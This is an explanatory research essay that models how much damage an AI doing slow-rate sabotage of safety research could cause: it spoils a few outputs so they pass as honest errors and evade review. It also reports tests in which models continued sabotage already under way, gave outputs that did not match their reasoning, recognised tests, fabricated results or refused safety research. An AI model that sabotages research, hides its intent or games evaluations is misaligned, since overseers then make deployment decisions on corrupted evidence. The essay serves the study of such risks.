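# Modeling how much slow-rate sabotage damages an automated research program

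## The research program, the saboteur and the quantities to be estimated

AI companies now hand part of their safety research to AI systems. These systems write and run experiments, build tests of how a new model behaves and draft reports on the results, and the companies rely on that work when they decide whether the new model is safe to use. A system with a hidden aim could do most of this work well and deliberately spoil a small fraction of it. Companies consider this pathway to harm in their own risk reports. The damage would depend on how each spoiled result is used, as well as on how many there are. One false result may be rejected in review, while another affects dozens of later experiments or sways the decision to release a model. Estimating the damage therefore requires following false results through these stages and quantifying what happens at each.

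### The program as a loop

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, sketch how such a program would run. They work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and they treat AI development as a sequence of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks largely by themselves), numbered 0, 1, 2 and upward, each more capable than the last. Many copies of Agent N work alongside human researchers on how to make Agent N+1 safe. The researchers then gather the findings into an overall safety assessment, which comes down to one probability:

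P(Agent N+1 is not scheming | evidence)

Scheming here means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The estimated probability that a model is not scheming should be calibrated, so that about 95% of the models given a probability of 95% are not scheming. If the assessment of Agent N+1 is good enough, the company deploys it, and it joins the workforce that studies Agent N+2. A safety decision is a choice, based on this research, to deploy a model, train it further or hold it back.

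Agent 0 helps produce the evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 helps produce the evidence about Agent 2, and so on, so the plan depends on Agent 0 not scheming. If Agent 0 were wrongly judged not to be scheming, a schemer would help assess its own successor. Bowkis and colleagues therefore say that when the new model will itself do research, the assessment must also cover how likely it is that people can check that model's work well enough to judge the next model.

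Agents take over more of the work with each pass through the loop. Early on, people set the targets and put the assessment together, while agents run experiments, generate test environments and search for bad behavior. Later, the agents propose the research directions and metrics, and increasingly write the assessments too. People are then roughly in the position of a funding body reading its grant holders' reports. Bowkis and colleagues list sabotage as one way the program could fail but set it aside, because their subject is the errors of agents that are not scheming. Much of their analysis still applies to sabotage, because a saboteur's work has to pass for an honest agent's.

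### How much of the work AI already does

Most of the figures on AI's share of AI research come from the companies themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the most detailed set in September 2026. It used a scale from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Claude led (AL4) 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none that Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

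The 26% covers all of Anthropic's AI research and development, most of which aims at more capable models, so the share of *safety* research that Claude leads could be different. Indirect evidence suggests that safety research is more automated than average. In a sample week in July, safety work took about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development, but about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven work.

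OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Its next goal is an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) by March 2028. OpenAI describes its progress toward that goal as strong, according to The Indian Express, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

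The newest evidence dates from November 2026, and some of it comes from outside the companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Its researchers attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI, with much uncertainty, as CNA reported in *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. They also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training entirely by itself.

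This is better than self-report, but readers cannot check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Some of the remaining evidence is weak. In informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR (2026) had argued in May, when discussing an earlier Anthropic survey, that people are poorly calibrated on such questions.

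On November 10 Anthropic declared in a filing to investors that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-driven acceleration, which is two years' progress at the baseline rate in one year. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The forecasts behind the declaration are not public. Cotra (2026) had already concluded from METR's public findings, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic was past the threshold.

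Human attention has not grown at the same pace. Business Today reports in *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* that AI agents at Anthropic overtook people in working hours in March 2026, and that they now spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person's input. According to Mint, the company's automated monitoring systems flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and about 50 reach a human. Those systems look for threats in what agents do, so they provide little evidence about whether a finished research report is correct. 80,000 Hours observed in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that as the loop speeds up, each turn leaves less time to verify a new model before it starts to help build the next.

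### What counts as slow-rate sabotage

In slow-rate sabotage, an AI deliberately spoils a small share of its research outputs over a long period, does the rest of its work properly, and presents all of it as its best effort. A research output is one finished unit of work, such as an experiment with its report, an evaluation (a test of what a model can do or tends to do) or a software tool. The sabotage rate, s, is the share of research outputs that the AI has deliberately spoiled.

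The honest error rate, e, is the share of unsabotaged outputs that are wrong by mistake. Mistakes occur where the work is hard or the training was poor, whereas a saboteur can choose which outputs to corrupt. But a reviewer looking at a single wrong result may be unable to tell whether it is a mistake or sabotage. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to expect the two to look very similar. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. An agent can therefore produce errors that look well hidden without trying to deceive anyone.

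When an AI refuses a task, the team knows that the work is missing and can give it to a person or to another model, so the harm is delay. An AI that instead hands in poor work while claiming to have tried hard counts here as a saboteur.

A single catastrophic act, such as an AI copying itself out of its developer's computers, succeeds or fails on one occasion, and people want to know the probability that it succeeds. Slow-rate sabotage doesn't depend on any one occasion, so the AI can tolerate having much of its sabotage rejected, as long as reviewers attribute the rejections to ordinary mistakes.

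That is the main reason a low rate could matter. If every spoiled output looks like an ordinary error, nobody opens an investigation and the sabotage can continue for as long as the program runs. The other reason is that researchers usually build on earlier tools, datasets and conclusions. A dependency graph is a diagram of which outputs rely on which earlier ones, and a false result near its root can affect many others. Bowkis and colleagues describe a case of this with honest agents, in which the agents devise their own safety metrics and a flaw in a metric passes into all the later research that optimizes against it.

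Against this stands the record of science, which has always contained false results and has made progress anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905. Physics recovered because people went on testing and revising. AI research has some advantages here that other sciences lack, since a team can rerun an experiment on a model cheaply and change almost anything about it. AI can do some of the rerunning too. Anthropic, in *When AI builds itself*, cites CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI receives the code and data of a published paper and has to reproduce the results: success rates went from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the ceiling fifteen months later. (A rerun of this sort would catch invented numbers. It would not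 catch an experiment whose code faithfully computes the wrong thing.)

Bowkis and colleagues accept that iteration corrects errors in most fields, though less well where hypotheses are hard to verify, as in psychology. They doubt that safety research can rely on it. A physicist who believed in the aether could wait for a better experiment, but an overconfident safety assessment may lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the flaw. The damage from sabotage therefore depends heavily on correction latency, the time between the acceptance of a false result and the discovery that it is false. Its mean is 1/λ, where λ is the rate at which people discover such results. If corrections come well before the safety decision, the scientific record is fairly reliable and a low sabotage rate does little harm, but if they come after it, the record provides little assurance.

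### Four kinds of damage

Suppose an AI builds a tool to search a model's conversations for signs of deception, but deliberately designs it to miss one kind. The harm can take four forms, which need to be measured separately.

Wasted effort is the labour and computing power that go into making the bad tool, reviewing it, and redoing any work that relied on it. Some effort is wasted even when a reviewer rejects the tool on the first day.

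The team starts to hold a false belief when the tool passes review and they trust its clean results. A surviving flaw is a spoiled or mistaken output that has passed review and people still believe. The natural measure is the number of surviving flaws on a given date, because people keep adding new ones and finding old ones.

The team may also stop work on a method for reducing deception because the tool finds so little of it. This is an example of wrong direction, in which the program studies the wrong questions. An AI can cause this without making any false statements, by proposing dull projects and praising them. In that case, counting false results will not reveal the loss. Bowkis and colleagues include steering a body of research among the tasks in which human judgement is systematically flawed.

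A wrong safety decision is the harm that people outside the laboratory would feel. A result is decisive if reversing it would change a safety decision, and a safety decision is flipped if surviving flaws change its outcome. Results that share an assumption can fail together, so the likelihood of a flipped decision depends on more than the number of flaws.

The four quantities don't convert into one another at a fixed rate. A program with a hundred surviving flaws in minor papers could still make the right decisions, while a program with only one surviving flaw could release a model it should have held back.

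### The example program

The calculation uses one invented research program as its example throughout. Its numbers are round figures chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow, not estimates of real quantities.

| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Research outputs, spread evenly over 12 months | | 1,000 |
| Sabotage rate | s | 2% |
| Honest error rate, among unsabotaged outputs | e | 10% |
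| Detection rate, for sabotage and for honest error | d | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | f | 10% |
| Mean correction latency | 1/λ | 6 months |
| Decisive results | | 12 |
| Safety decisions | | 1, at month 12 |

The detection rate, d, is the chance that checking rejects a spoiled output, whether or not anyone realizes the damage was deliberate. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that checking rejects a sound output. Checking covers every human or automated step between a finished output and its acceptance.

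At s = 2% the AI spoils 20 outputs in the year. If the checks are independent, the chance that all 20 pass is 0.5 to the power of 20, or about one in a million, so the AI has to expect rejections. The background of honest error, which is about five times as large as the sabotage, protects it. The 20 spoiled outputs also outnumber the 12 decisive results, and an AI that knew which results were decisive could do far more harm at the same rate than one that chose outputs at random.

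Several of the simplifications favor the program. An AI that understands its reviewers would choose flaws they tend to miss, so d would be lower for sabotage than for honest error. A single decision after twelve months is also slow by current standards. The Indian Express listed three internal Anthropic models whose training runs all ended between July and October 2026, and unreleased models of this kind drove the speed-up METR measured. A company can thus start using a new model internally well before releasing it, and that decision is a safety decision too.

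The calculation also yields the break-even detection rate, d*, at which delegated research does as much good as harm. The company benefits from delegating research to an AI that sabotages some of the work only when d is above d*. Reviewers can raise d by rejecting more work, but f then tends to rise too. Rejecting everything would raise d to 100% but leave the company with no research from the AI.

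## From a sabotage rate to a number of false results

Estimating the damage starts with counting the false results that the company accepts. Suppose a program produces N outputs and the AI sabotages a fraction s of them, or Ns. Of the other N(1 − s), a fraction e are wrong by mistake, which gives N(1 − s)e honest errors and N(1 − s)(1 − e) sound outputs. Review rejects a fraction d of both the sabotaged and the mistaken outputs, rejects a fraction f of the sound ones, and accepts the rest.

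| Example program | Produced | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotaged | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Mistaken | 98 | 49 | 49 |
| Sound | 882 | about 794 | about 88 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 853 | about 147 |

The share of all outputs that pass review is

A = (1 − d)[s + (1 − s)e] + (1 − f)(1 − s)(1 − e)

Dividing by A gives the make-up of the accepted results:

sabotaged share = (1 − d)s / A

wrong share, from either cause = (1 − d)[s + (1 − s)e] / A

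In the example program, about 1.2% of accepted results are sabotaged and 6.9% are wrong. These are the shares at acceptance, before anyone finds a flaw.

Without sabotage, the same program would accept 860 results, of which 50 (5.8%) would be wrong. Sabotage therefore adds nine surviving flaws rather than ten, because the AI picks outputs to sabotage at random, and a tenth of them would have been wrong anyway. Review helps in both cases, but only because d is larger than f. It multiplies the odds that an output is wrong by (1 − d)/(1 − f), which is 0.56 here. If d and f were equal, review would work no better than discarding outputs at random.

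The count uses one detection rate for sabotage and for honest error, although the rate for sabotage is probably lower. If reviewers caught only a quarter of the sabotage, 15 spoiled outputs would survive and 7.5% of accepted results would be wrong. If they caught none of it, the figure would be 8.0%. So a 2% sabotage rate can't make the accepted results much less accurate on average, however well the AI hides its work. (The 2% is itself an assumption: in tests by UK AISI, the government institute where Bowkis and colleagues work, two recent Claude models did not spontaneously sabotage safety research.)

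### What the rejected work contains

Reviewers in the example program reject about 147 outputs, of which 10 (7%) were sabotaged, 49 contain honest mistakes, and 88 are sound. Investigating every rejection for sabotage would therefore lead to about 14 fruitless investigations for each one that found it. Still, a rejection raises the chance that an output was sabotaged from 2% to 7%.

Statisticians call this the base-rate effect. When a test looks for something rare, most of its alarms are false even if the test is fairly good. Fienberg (2002), in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, illustrated it with an imaginary agency that has 10 spies among 10,000 employees. About 1,600 people would fail a lie-detector test sensitive enough to catch 80% of the spies, and only eight of them would be spies. If the agency adjusted the test so that only about 40 innocent people failed, it would catch only two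 of the 10 spies. Stefan Axelsson made the same argument in 2000 about software that looks for intruders in computer networks. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that researchers in that field still had no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

According to *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), alerts are a sound basis for action only when the expected number of false alerts is far below the expected number of true ones. The example program falls far short of this condition, with 137 other rejections to 10 sabotaged outputs. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) estimate that if 1% of AI safety research projects involved sabotage, only about 1.6% of the projects their auditors flagged would involve it.

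Finding sabotage through research review is harder than catching spies with a lie detector, because honest mistakes also deserve rejection. A better lie detector would fail fewer innocent people, whereas better reviewers would reject fewer sound outputs but more honest mistakes. In the example program, perfect reviewers, who rejected every wrong output and no sound one, would reject 118 outputs, of which 20 (17%) would be sabotage. That share rises further only if honest work improves or if reviewers look for intent as well as error. Halving the honest error rate to 5% would raise it to 29%.

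### Caught as wrong, recognized as deliberate

Rejecting a spoiled output doesn't stop the AI from spoiling the next one unless somebody realizes that the flaw was deliberate. Let q be the share of caught sabotage that reviewers recognize as deliberate. Each act then has a chance dq of exposing the AI, and the chance of at least one recognition in a year is

1 − (1 − dq)^(Ns)

With d = 50% and q = 2%, each act carries a 1% risk of recognition, and a year's 20 acts give about an 18% chance of at least one recognition. Recognition becomes more likely than not at the 69th act, after about three and a half years. At q = 10%, the chance within one year would be 64%, although reviewers would catch the same number of spoiled outputs. The formula treats the acts as independent and depends only on the product of d and q. Doubling either therefore has the same effect on the chance of recognition, but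 only raising d also keeps more false results out.

The 2% is an illustration, and the record of human science doesn't provide a better number. *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarizes a study by Nath and colleagues of 395 articles retracted between 1982 and 2002, which attributed 27.1% to misconduct and 61.8% to unintentional error. Fang and colleagues, whose study is described in *Misconduct Policies in High-Impact Biomedical Journals*, reviewed 2,047 retractions up to May 2012 and found almost the reverse, with 67.4% due to misconduct and 21.3% to error. Part of the gap may come from what each team counted as misconduct, since duplicate publication and plagiarism make up 24 percentage points of Fang's figure. Fang and colleagues also suspected that vague or misleading retraction notices hid more fraud. Estimating q would require knowing how many deliberate falsehoods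 passed as mistakes, but these studies start from the reason given for the retraction.

### The 2005 formula behind the count

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, asked how likely a claimed finding in medicine is to be true. He adapted the reasoning that doctors use to interpret diagnostic tests, as *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* explains. Let R be the number of true relationships that a field tests, divided by the number of false ones. A study detects a true relationship with probability 1 − β (its power) and reports a false one with probability α. The share of claimed findings that are true, or positive predictive value (PPV), is then

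PPV = (1 − β)R / (R − βR + α)

A finding is more likely true than false only if (1 − β)R is greater than α. Ioannidis worked through a search for schizophrenia genes in which about 10 of 100,000 candidates matter, so R is 1 in 10,000. With 60% power and α = 5%, a positive result has about a 12 in 10,000 chance of being true.

The count for the example program uses the same formula with different labels. Sound outputs replace true relationships, so R is 882/118, or about 7.5. Acceptance by reviewers replaces a statistically significant result, so 1 − β becomes 1 − f = 0.9 and α becomes 1 − d = 0.5. The PPV is 93.1%, leaving the 6.9% of accepted results that are wrong. The reviewers accept false work at ten times the gene study's rate, but the program's PPV is still far higher because most of the outputs they review are sound.

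Ioannidis added a term for bias, by which he meant faults of design, analysis or reporting that produce findings where there should be none. In his model, researchers present a share u of their would-be negative results as positive, which raises the chance of a false finding from α to α + u(1 − α). The formula comes from a table that Ioannidis (2022), *Correction*, reprinted to restore missing parentheses. A bias of u = 10% lowers the chance that a schizophrenia finding is true from 12 to 4.4 in 10,000.

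Sabotage resembles this bias, but two of his simplifications don't fit it. He assumed that u is the same for true and false relationships because researchers usually can't know which are which. An AI may have a good idea of the right answer, and it could then sabotage only outputs that would otherwise have been correct. He also counted only claims that a relationship exists, and thought that "reverse bias", which hides true findings, was probably less common. Safety teams, however, rely heavily on negative results, such as a test that finds no deception in a new model. An AI that wanted a dangerous model released would have a strong reason to hide true findings.

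Goodman and Greenland (2007) criticized the formula in a response with the same main title, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*. They called the argument partly circular because the only kinds of study whose findings came out more than 50% likely to be true were those to which Ioannidis had given at least even odds beforehand. They also objected that he used only the verdict "significant" and ignored the strength of the evidence, and that even his smallest bias term removed most of a study's evidential weight. Ioannidis (2007) replied, under the same main title, that the equations accept any value of α and that the findings in his own examples ranged from 0.1% to 85% likely to be true.

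Much of the criticism applies to the count as well. The 6.9% is calculated from four assumed rates, so it isn't evidence that a real program is in good or bad shape. The count also treats every acceptance the same, although a reviewer who has rerun an experiment has better grounds for accepting the result than one who has skimmed the report.

The reply also shows that even with no chance errors, PPV can't exceed 1 − u/(R + u), so better statistics alone can't remove the effect of bias. Sabotage sets a similar limit. If the AI made no honest mistakes (e = 0), 10 spoiled outputs would still pass review alongside 882 sound ones, so 1.1% of accepted results would be wrong.

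### Three damage curves

Let x be the number of sabotaged outputs that pass review. The simplest assumption is that damage is proportional to x, so each spoiled result does about as much harm as the next. This is plausible when the results are small and separate, such as a thousand measurements that different people use for different minor purposes. *Low stakes alignment* argues more generally that if the stakes of any single AI decision are always low, average performance is what matters. The argument depends on people being able to retrain a misbehaving system before it does anything irreversible. They may not have time to do so when a research program's results inform a decision about releasing a model.

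Damage could instead follow a *threshold* curve, staying low until x reaches some level and then jumping. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2018) models how a scientific community comes to accept a claim as fact or drop it. Each published result for the claim raises belief in it and each one against lowers it, but readers don't allow for unpublished negative results. In one example, tests support a true claim 60% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, and researchers publish every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones. The false claim is then likely to become accepted fact. By the paper's formula for the average change in belief, at these error rates belief in the false claim tends to rise if researchers publish less than about 40% of negative results and fall if they publish more. An AI that spoiled negative results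 would reduce the share published, which would have little effect in a field that publishes nearly everything and a large effect in one already close to 40%.

The curve may be *accelerating*, with each further flaw doing more harm than the last, because bad research also weakens the means of correcting it. McElreath and Smaldino (2018), in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, simulated researchers who test new hypotheses and repeat old tests. Nobody in the model was biased or dishonest, but many first findings were still false unless true hypotheses were common, as Ioannidis had calculated. The weaknesses that produced false findings also made replications unreliable. Under favorable conditions, with one hypothesis in ten true, most claims that had been successfully replicated once were true. With weaker studies and more false positives, a claim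 needed at least three more positive results than negative ones to be probably true, even where true hypotheses were common. Sabotage of shared methods could therefore both add errors and slow their removal.

*Dynamical models of AI governability*, a simulation by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, shows how much this kind of feedback can matter. It models AIs that help build the next AI, with some of their work making later systems harder to oversee. The share of such uncooperative work levels off near 5% if it arises only by accident, but at about 25% on the central estimates if it also reproduces itself. Those estimates treat all misbehavior as self-reproducing, which EleutherAI accepts is not true today. If only a tenth of it were, the share would end up around 1.5%.

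A count from one program can't show which curve applies. Suppose that ten surviving sabotaged outputs do 10 units of damage. The proportional curve could then be x, the accelerating curve x²/10, and the threshold curve zero below eight survivors and 10 units from eight upward. All three fit the example program exactly, but they disagree about what would happen at any other sabotage rate:

| Sabotage rate | Expected survivors (x) | Proportional | Threshold | Accelerating |
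|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4% | 20 | 20 | 10 | 40 |

Halving the sabotage rate removes half the damage on one curve, three-quarters on another and all of it on the third. To choose between the curves, a company would have to know how its researchers use the results. Watching the count over time helps somewhat in predicting the outcome. In the EleutherAI simulations, 35% of all runs ended well, compared with 60% of runs in which observed misbehavior was no higher than today's when AI labor matched human labor. But for every good run, there was a bad run whose observed misbehavior stayed within two percentage points of the good run's indefinitely.

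The estimate also depends on whether reviewers would catch the flaws independently or together. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI outputs to be more correlated than human ones, because the agents share weights, training and data. If reviewers catch each of the 20 spoiled outputs independently, between 6 and 14 will survive about 96% of the time. If all 20 rely on the same trick, reviewers may catch all of them or none, and the expected number of survivors is still 10. The expected damage on the proportional curve is 10 units in both cases. When the flaws share one trick, expected damage falls from about 8.7 units to 5 on the threshold curve and rises from 10.5 to 20 on the accelerating curve.

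## Measured rates of sabotage, honest error and detection

The example program assumes that the AI sabotages 2% of its outputs and gets 10% of the others wrong, and that reviewers reject half of the bad work. Researchers have begun to measure these rates. Tests for sabotage have found none so far, which limits how high the rate could be under test conditions. Honest error is common and varies widely between AI systems. There is very little evidence on how often reviewers catch sabotage.

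### Tests for spontaneous sabotage

The most direct evidence on s comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which covers four Claude models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, and pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview). Each model played a research agent inside an AI company and worked through whole tasks without human help. The tasks came from 297 scenarios, which differed in the purpose of the research, its method, and whether it threatened the continued operation of the model under test. Other language models graded the transcripts, with human review. None of the four models sabotaged research spontaneously. The graders flagged a few cases, but the reviewers attributed these to grading errors.

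*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports the same result from an earlier round of tests on three older Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5. In these tests, an "evaluator" model writes the user's messages and invents the output of any command the tested model runs. People reviewed a subset of the transcripts that the grader had flagged and found only false alarms. Two of the Claude models often refused safety research that they described as inappropriate or concerning, and a refusal is little evidence of whether the model would have sabotaged the task. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused, so their clean results are more informative.

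Kirk, Souly and colleagues, in a paper with the same title as UK AISI's summary, add that all four newer models sometimes completed tasks only partially. This could be due to limited ability or limited effort, and a transcript may not show which. Other developers' models may behave differently. Shenoy and colleagues cite a 2026 report in which OpenAI described signs of covert underperformance in some models.

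UK AISI also tested whether models continue sabotage that is already under way. A separate model wrote the first part of a task, in which an AI had begun to undermine the research, and the tested model continued from there. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued after earlier reasoning about sabotage, its output to the user didn't match its reasoning. The figure for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5–8%, and UK AISI doesn't know what causes the difference.

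These percentages are not sabotage rates, because they apply only to tasks that another AI has already started to spoil. This could happen where several models share a project and one takes over from another. Even so, at a continuation rate of 7%, about 29% of a model's tasks would have to arrive already sabotaged for the model to continue sabotage in 2% of its work. (A model that doesn't continue the sabotage may still leave the earlier damage in place.)

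### What a clean test rules out

Finding no sabotage in n trials doesn't show that s is zero. If the AI sabotages each task independently with probability s, the chance of seeing no sabotage in n tasks is (1 − s)^n. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − s)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − s) ≈ −3. For small s, ln(1 − s) is close to −s, so

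s ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With one trial for each of the 297 scenarios, the ceiling is 3/297, or about 1%. In the example program, a rate of 1% would mean 10 sabotaged outputs a year, half the number assumed. If the true rate were 2%, a clean run of 297 trials would happen only about once in 400 attempts. On this evidence alone, the example program's 2% looks too high for the models UK AISI tested. Lowering the ceiling to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean trials.

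However, the rule assumes independent trials, and the scenarios recombine a limited set of purposes, methods and threats. A model that behaves well in one scenario will probably behave well in very similar ones. If the 297 scenarios amounted to 30 groups of near-copies, the effective n would be 30 and the ceiling would be 10%.

The rule also assumes that the graders notice every case of sabotage. If they notice only a share g, the ceiling rises to 3/(gn). At g = 50% it would be 2%, the same as the rate in the example program. Reviewing flagged transcripts removes false alarms but doesn't recover sabotage that the graders missed. An estimate of s therefore depends on g, which nobody has measured because the tests have produced no confirmed sabotage on which to check the graders.

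The third difficulty is that a model may recognize a test and behave better because of it. Let t be the share of trials in which this happens. Those trials reveal nothing about how the model behaves in ordinary work, so the ceiling becomes

s ≈ 3 / [n × g × (1 − t)]

With g and t both at 50%, this gives about 4%. If the model recognizes every test, the formula gives no ceiling at all.

UK AISI found that all four of the newer models could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked, but a model may have this ability without using it. Souly and colleagues also counted how often a model raised the possibility of a test unprompted. With reasoning on, the pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. According to Kirk and colleagues, the rate was notably elevated in the pre-release version of Opus 4.7, the only one of the four newer models that never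 continued sabotage. A model can also suspect a test without mentioning it, and these counts would not include such cases.

More realistic simulations solve only part of this problem. When Souly and colleagues ran ordinary coding tasks in their simulated environment, the best model picked out the simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were still easier to recognize, so models seem to have recognized the test from the tasks themselves. A model might be just as suspicious if a company gave it the same task as real work. If so, the test would predict its real behavior better than the recognition rates suggest.

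The ceiling applies only to the models tested and to similar conditions. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that a model might sabotage research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught, or only after a trigger missing from the test scenarios. Results from one model are also a poor guide to the next. UK AISI tested Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 with the same methods, and one continued sabotage while the other never did.

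### Honest error in AI research

Honest error is easier to measure because it is common. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents write 117 computer science papers, from choosing an idea to finishing the manuscript. The agents were OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4), Anthropic's Claude Code (Opus 4.6) and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code (K2.5). Each wrote 39 papers, three on each of 13 topics. Two of the researchers checked every paper against the code, logs and result files behind it.

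| Share of papers with: | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results or settings that don't match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% | 38% |
| False references | 8% | 36% | 72% | 38% |
| Underpowered experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% | 50% |
| Plans not followed | 21% | 18% | 33% | 24% |

An experiment is underpowered if it is too small to support its conclusion, for instance because it uses one small dataset or runs a random process only once. The last row covers work that the agent planned or claimed but didn't carry out, such as a comparison with an existing method.

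The first row comes closest to the honest error rate, e, because a paper that contradicts its own data contains a false statement about the experiment, whereas a paper with an underpowered study or a false reference may still have the right result. By this measure, e ranges from 5% to 77%, and the example program's 10% is near the bottom of that range. The samples are small. For example, two of Codex's 39 papers had mismatches, which is compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 17%.

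The honest error rate, e, affects the example program more than the sabotage does. Sabotage at 2% added only about one percentage point to the share of accepted results that are wrong. Raising e from 10% to Claude Code's 31% would lift that share from 6.9% to 21%. Sabotage would also become harder to pick out, because it would make up about 4% of rejected outputs instead of 7%.

But a paper usually reports several results, and one bad number is enough to put it in the first row, so the error rate per paper is higher than the rate per result. If each paper contained ten separate results, an error rate of 3.6% per result would produce mismatches in about 31% of papers. A company that counts each experiment as one output should therefore expect a lower e than the table suggests.

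The agents in the study worked with only light guidance, whereas a company's researchers would normally discuss the plan and look at interim results. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since. Zhang and colleagues didn't check human papers against their files in the same way, so we can't tell from the study whether people make fewer errors of this kind. When they gave Codex eight newer processors instead of one, the average review score of its papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. They suggest that Kimi Code's rate was high partly because it left time unused, spending about four hours on a paper while Claude Code spent 13.

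Some of these errors are hard to classify as honest. Kimi Code reported results from comparisons it had never run, and Claude Code occasionally made up results when experiments failed. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* similarly found that Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on a set of long software tasks. If every such case counted as sabotage, s would be far above 2%. They fit better under e, because they seem to occur when the work is difficult and the agent is trying to appear finished, and nothing suggests that the agent chose them to influence a safety decision. A company still needs to distinguish them from sabotage, because better training or easier tasks should reduce this kind of fabrication but might do nothing about an AI with a hidden aim.

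Outsiders can rarely repeat this sort of check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 automated research systems and found that 83% released their code. Only 38% released the random seeds (the starting values that determine a program's random choices) or the execution records that a reviewer would need to reproduce a run.

### The detection rate

Shenoy and colleagues reported that people were little better than chance at telling sabotaged safety research from honest research, and that the best AI models may have been somewhat better.

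If reviewers in the example program performed at chance, they would reject sabotaged outputs as often as sound ones, so d for sabotage would equal f. At f = 10%, 18 of the 20 sabotaged outputs would pass review instead of 10, and 7.8% of accepted results would be wrong instead of 6.9%.

This doesn't determine d, which counts every rejection of a spoiled output, whether or not anyone suspects sabotage. Ordinary quality control could therefore catch more spoiled outputs than an audit for sabotage, or fewer if reviewers spend only a few minutes on each one. The 50% figure is best treated as an optimistic assumption for sabotage. There is more evidence on honest error, because researchers have studied how often human and AI peer reviewers catch mistakes.

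### Anthropic's risk ratings

Anthropic has to judge these quantities when it assesses its own models, but it publishes verbal ratings rather than rates. In a pilot report for the company, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic reached almost the same conclusion in its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 and in its *Risk Report*, a broader assessment of the company's activities.

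The Risk Report lists eight pathways by which an AI could cause such harm, two of which concern safety research. In the diffuse pathway, the AI often performs a little worse than it could. In the targeted pathway, it tampers with a few important pieces of work.

| | Diffuse | Targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of bad acts required | High | Low |
| Complexity | Low | High |
| Reassurance from the model's apparent lack of inclination | Strong | Moderate |
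| Reassurance from monitoring | Weak | Moderate |
| METR's view of Anthropic's low-risk judgment | Mostly agrees | Agrees |

Anthropic's case on diffuse sabotage therefore rests more on s being close to zero than on d being high. The company isn't confident that it could detect the effect by looking for unusually poor performance in some areas of research. Its one rough estimate of the damage, in terms of wasted effort, is that selective underperformance would be unlikely to more than quadruple the time needed for a specific experiment or safeguard. The estimate depends on people taking part in every critical stage of the work, and Anthropic expects this protection to weaken as it automates more safety research.

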